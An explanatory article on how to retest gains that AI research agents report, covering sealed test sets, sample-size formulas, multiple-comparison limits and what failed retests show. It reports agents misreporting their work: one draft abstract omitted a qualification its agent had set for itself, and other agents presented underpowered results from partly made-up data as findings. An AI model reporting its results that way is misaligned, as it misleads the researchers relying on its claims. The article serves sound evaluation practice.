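The outside sycophancy benchmark was a proper retest for A3 because its agent hadn't used it in its search. In August, two parts of the same benchmark were among the scores used in the search, so a good result on those parts was no longer evidence that a fix was general.

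A3 also did less well on Llama 3.1 8B. It reduced sycophantic failures by only a little over two percentage points, because the agent devoted 85% of the training data to preserving the model's general abilities. This caution was justified, since Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark fell from 46% to 12% when the researchers reused training settings they had tuned by hand for Qwen.

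## How should a retest be designed, and what does a failure show?

A retest plan should fix every test and pass mark before anyone sees a result, and schedule the tests that use the fewest resources first. A failed test counts against a gain only if the test was large enough to detect that gain, and 200 items are usually too few.

### A plan for 150 candidates

Suppose an agent has tried 150 training recipes for a question-answering model, and a new recipe has to add at least 3 points to be worth adopting. The best three, A, B and C, led the standard recipe by 5.4, 5.2 and 5.0 points in the search. Scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The researchers write down this plan:

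1. Tune the baseline with as many tries as the agent had, then freeze its code and that of the three finalists.
2. Train all four recipes with 12 new seeds each and score them on the old items. Drop any finalist that gains less than 1.5 points on average.
3. Open a sealed set of 1,750 items once and score the remaining finalists and the baseline on it. A finalist passes if it clears Holm's limit for the number of finalists tested.
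4. Train the best finalist that passed, and the baseline, on a new benchmark for the same ability. The gain carries over if its 95% confidence interval lies above zero.
5. Train both on a model ten times the size, with six seeds each, and apply the same rule.

The results below are invented. Gains are in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Step | Cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
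| New seeds | 48 small runs | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Sealed set | 1,750 labelled items | – | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5), p = 0.003 | 1.5 (−0.3 to 3.3), p = 0.10 |
| New benchmark | 24 small runs | – | 2.2 (0.4 to 4.0) | – |
| Larger model | 12 large runs | – | 0.6 (−0.9 to 2.1) | – |

Most of recipe A's lead came from lucky training runs. On the sealed set, B's p-value meets Holm's limit of 0.025 for the smaller of two p-values, but C doesn't pass. B's gain also carries over to the new benchmark. On the larger model, B's interval excludes a gain of 3 points, so the researchers can recommend B only for small models.

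New seeds come first because they use up only computing time. With 12 seeds per recipe, the average gain has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A recipe that is really worth 3 points on the old items would miss the 1.5-point mark less than 1% of the time, and a useless one would reach it just as rarely. The sealed set comes next because the researchers can open it only once and shouldn't waste it on a recipe like A. The larger model comes last because each of its runs takes about as much compute as ten small ones. Taking all three finalists that far would have doubled the compute for the step, from the equivalent of 120 small runs to 240.

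The baseline needs tuning because an agent's gain can otherwise include improvements unrelated to its idea. In the benchmark of Zou and colleagues, agents had 100 steps to improve on a fixed baseline. If an agent there found a new loss function and a better learning rate, the learning rate might have improved the baseline too. Likewise, if the researchers later retune B for the larger model, the baseline should get the same number of tries, and neither should be tuned on the final test items.

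Some agents already carry out parts of such a plan. The one in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures the baseline's noise across seeds, reruns its top few configurations on fresh seeds, and then removes its edits one at a time to see which matter. Researchers should finish any such pruning before they open the sealed set, because a pruned recipe is a new candidate.

The agent shouldn't apply the rules itself, though. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that planned control runs with shuffled data and with other random seeds. The controls changed the result as much as the real data did. The agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim if this happened, but its draft abstract presented the effect without the qualification. A reviewer who reran the code reproduced the numbers exactly, so the paper would have passed a check of reproducibility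 alone.

### How many items does the sealed set need?

As with the ImageNet models, the gain of one model over another on the same n items has a standard error of about √(d/n), where d is the share of items that only one of them gets right. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gain δ 80% of the time if δ is 2.8 of these standard errors. Solving δ = 2.8√(d/n) for n gives

n = 7.84 d/δ²

If the two systems disagree on 15% of items (d = 0.15) and the gain is 3 points, the retest needs 7.84 × 0.15/0.03² ≈ 1,307 items. Researchers can estimate d by counting disagreements on the search set, without opening the sealed set.

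| Items on which only one model is right | Needed for 3 points, one finalist | Needed for 3 points, three finalists | Smallest gain that 200 items detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 436 | 582 | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 871 | 1,163 | 6.3 points |
| 15% | 1,307 | 1,745 | 7.7 points |
| 20% | 1,742 | 2,326 | 8.9 points |

The column for three finalists uses Holm's strictest limit, 0.05/3, because nobody knows in advance how many will survive the new seeds. Averaging scores over all 12 models per recipe removes some of the noise from individual items, but random variation between training runs adds some back. The example assumes that these effects roughly cancel, leaving a standard error of 0.9 points.

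With 200 items and d = 0.15, the two models disagree on about 30 items. The candidate has to win at least 21 of those, a gain of 6 points, for the result to be significant. A real gain of 3 points has only about a one-in-five chance of reaching significance, and when it does, the measured gain averages about 7 points. So a test this small misses most real gains of that size and exaggerates the ones it finds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) credits Card and colleagues with documenting this exaggeration in language research in 2020.

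Misusing the output of standard software can halve the calculated number of test items needed to compare two models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of comparing models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose answers have a correlation of 0.3. This comparison needs 1,028 shared items. Two common programs and a standard textbook formula give 736 items per model, a figure for separate test sets. Multiplying that figure by 0.7 to allow for the correlation gives 515, which is wrong because of the adjustment, not because of an error in the programs.

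Public benchmarks often have too few items to support their leaderboard rankings. Kotawala made 40 pairwise comparisons of five models across four benchmarks, one of which had about 10,000 items, and checked whether each benchmark was large enough to detect a gap of the size observed. The benchmarks were large enough for all 23 gaps above 5 points, but for none of the seven gaps of up to 2 points. Many agents report gains of 2 points or less.

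### Items that aren't independent

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. For groups of m items whose differences have a correlation of r, the required number of items grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten questions per passage and r = 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and 1,307 items become about 1,900.

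*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found in simulations that ignoring such groups understated the standard error of a model's score by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. Repeated runs of one task cause the same problem. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested an AI judge on 20 tasks, and the judge wrongly approved four runs, all of the same task. Counting runs suggested that the judge's true rate of false approvals was at most 20%, but counting tasks raised this limit to 37%.

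Whether to account for groups of related questions depends on the claim. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. By Kotawala's figures, 432 independent questions were enough to separate two leading models that scored 6.6 points apart, but treating the subjects as groups raised the number to 13,621 because the gap came mainly from a few subjects. The larger number is needed for a claim about subjects in general, but not for one about only these 14.

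NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy have wider intervals, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without differing clearly on the population. A retest of an agent's gain nearly always concerns accuracy on the population.

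Following official guidance on dividing the data would leave many benchmarks with too few items for the final test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80% of the data, and keeping 20 to 30% for the final result. It calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. On a 200-item safety benchmark, this split leaves 40 to 60 items for the final test. With d = 0.15, even 60 items can reliably detect only gains of 14 points or more. NAAIMES presents the percentages as a starting point and also recommends a power analysis, which is the calculation above.

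### Reporting what survived

The first reported gain is already fixed by the time of the retest, so researchers can get an interval for the surviving share by dividing both ends of the retest's interval by that gain. For recipe B, the sealed gain of 2.7 points is 52% of the reported 5.2, with an interval from 18% to 86%. For C, the share is 30%, with an interval from −5% to 65%. Both intervals are wide, so reporting only the shares would make the results look much more definite than they are.

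Comparing one retest with another takes more care, because both gains are noisy. The usual solution is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws items and training runs at random from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio each time. It then reports the range that contains 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, produces bootstrap intervals for the gain itself. For two models with right-or-wrong answers to the same items, it also offers McNemar's test, which checks whether the disagreements favour one model more than chance would. It uses an exact version of the test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, which can easily happen with 200 items.

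C failed the retest, but it may still be useful. Its interval runs from −0.3 to 3.3 points, so its true gain could be zero or the full 3 points that the researchers wanted. The drop from 3.7 points on the old items to 1.5 on the sealed ones is at least two standard errors, which suggests that some of C's gain was specific to the old items. B and C differ by only 1.2 points, which is too little to show that B is better. Researchers who publish B's gain should also publish C's, because reporting only the gains that pass makes the average reported gain too high.

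Researchers can conclude that a gain is gone only if the interval excludes any gain worth having, as B's did on the larger model. If the interval includes both zero and 3 points, the retest is undecided and needs more data. Researchers can plan a second sealed batch from the start and test each batch at the 2.5% level, but they can't keep adding items until the result becomes significant. Kotawala calculates that a rule that stays valid no matter how often they check the results needs about twice as many items.

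Agents make this mistake too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented underpowered negative results as substantive findings. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-call budget unspent.

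### What a failure can mean

When a gain really has shrunk, the step at which it shrank suggests a cause. But at each step, the drop could also have another explanation that wouldn't count against the method.

| Result | Likely cause | Rival explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost on new seeds | Training luck | The rerun used different code or settings | Repeat the original seed and see whether the original score returns |
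| Kept on new seeds, lost on a fresh sample | Luck in the old items, or adaptation to them | The new items are harder, or conditions have changed | Score two older methods with a known difference on both samples |
| Kept on a fresh sample, lost on a new benchmark | The method exploits something specific to the first source | The new benchmark measures something else, or is too hard for either model | Check whether a method known to improve the ability raises the score there |
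| Kept on a new benchmark, lost on a larger model | The method fixes a weakness of small models | A poor port, such as an unsuitable learning rate | Retune both recipes equally, and try a model of intermediate size |

The two older methods in the second row serve as a control because the agent never worked on either of them. Suppose they differ by 4 points on the old items. If their difference also shrinks to 2 points on the fresh sample, the new items probably shrink gains in general, and the agent's method isn't the cause. If they still differ by 4 points while the agent's gain disappears, luck or overfitting is more likely. This control would be useful in disputes like the one over ImageNet's new images, where lower scores alone couldn't establish the cause.

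A control is just as important on a new benchmark, because the benchmark may be too hard to show a real improvement, as in the Olmo 3 experiment. If no known method raises the score on a benchmark, a failure there is very weak evidence against the agent's method.

Diagnosing a failure also depends on changing one thing at a time. The retest on Claude Sonnet 4 changed several things at once, so its failure fits at least two rows of the table. In the plan above, B moved to the larger model but kept the original data, so the only open question is whether the recipe or the port was at fault.

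A single unlucky run can look like a basic limit of a method. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) retracts an earlier draft's claim that a score of 0 out of 14 was evidence of what a training update couldn't repair. The same update's success rate ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds, so a failure needs retesting on new seeds as much as a success does.

### How strict should the threshold be?

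Official guidance does not settle what a failed retest shows. NAAIMES calls for standard errors or confidence intervals but puts the interpretation of results outside its scope. It builds on voluntary draft guidance that NIST opened for public comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

Thresholds for accepting a gain vary widely. The training contests described earlier require p < 0.01. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025), which chooses between two versions of a statistical method, accepts the alternative once it leads by one standard error. An alternative with no real advantage would do that 16% of the time. The paper argues that the conventional 5% level protects against harmful false choices but gives up a large share of the available gains. It doesn't claim that its own threshold is best.

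*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) judges the significance threshold by the expected loss from mistakes and shows that a stricter threshold can increase that loss. Suppose that 100 finalists reach a sealed set, and that half have a true gain of 3 points and half have none. The set is large enough to detect a 3-point gain 80% of the time at the usual threshold. The last three columns add up the losses from all mistakes, counting each mistake of the less serious kind as 1.

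| A finalist passes if its lead is at least | False alarms | Missed gains | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a false alarm is ten times worse | Cost if a missed gain is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 standard error | 7.9 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 81.1 | 25.9 |
| 1.64 (one-sided 5%) | 2.5 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 31.2 | 64.5 |
| 1.96 (two-sided 5%) | 1.3 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 22.5 | 101.5 |
| 2.33 (one-sided 1%) | 0.5 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 159.4 |
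| 3.09 (one-sided 0.1%) | 0.05 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 307.1 |

The first two thresholds and the 1% level are each the best in the table for one weighting of the errors. The 0.1% level is never the best, even when a false alarm is ten times worse. It would do better if only a few of the finalists were good, which is likely when the search scores were noisy.

A strict final test suits research agents because they can usually produce another candidate soon, so missing a real gain does little harm, while a false gain becomes the starting point for later work. The case for a lenient test is strongest early in the plan, where a false alarm leads to only a few more runs before the next test catches it. The plan therefore sets a low bar for new seeds and a higher one for the sealed set.

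*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* argues for strict checks in systems that improve themselves unattended. It recommends a separate limit on false approvals, because only they let a harmful change through. Two of its checkers were about equally informative but seemed to make opposite mistakes. One approved 10% of bad results and rejected 21% of good ones, while the other approved 21% of bad results and rejected 12% of good ones. With only 20 tasks, the difference could be chance. Proving that a checker rarely approves bad results takes a lot of data. It must reject all of about 59 separate bad results to show with 95% confidence that its false approval rate is at most 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

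A threshold also affects what people submit. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) studies applicants who know the threshold and decide whether to apply. Once the test is strict enough that nobody with a product worse than the existing one finds it worthwhile to apply, making it stricter only excludes good products. This deterrent works poorly on an agent that loses nothing when a submission fails. Limiting the agent to three finalists gives it something to lose, because entering one recipe means leaving out another.

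Much of the disagreement comes from tests that are too small. If the researchers in the table doubled their sealed set and kept the two-sided 5% level, they would miss about one gain instead of ten, with no more false alarms.
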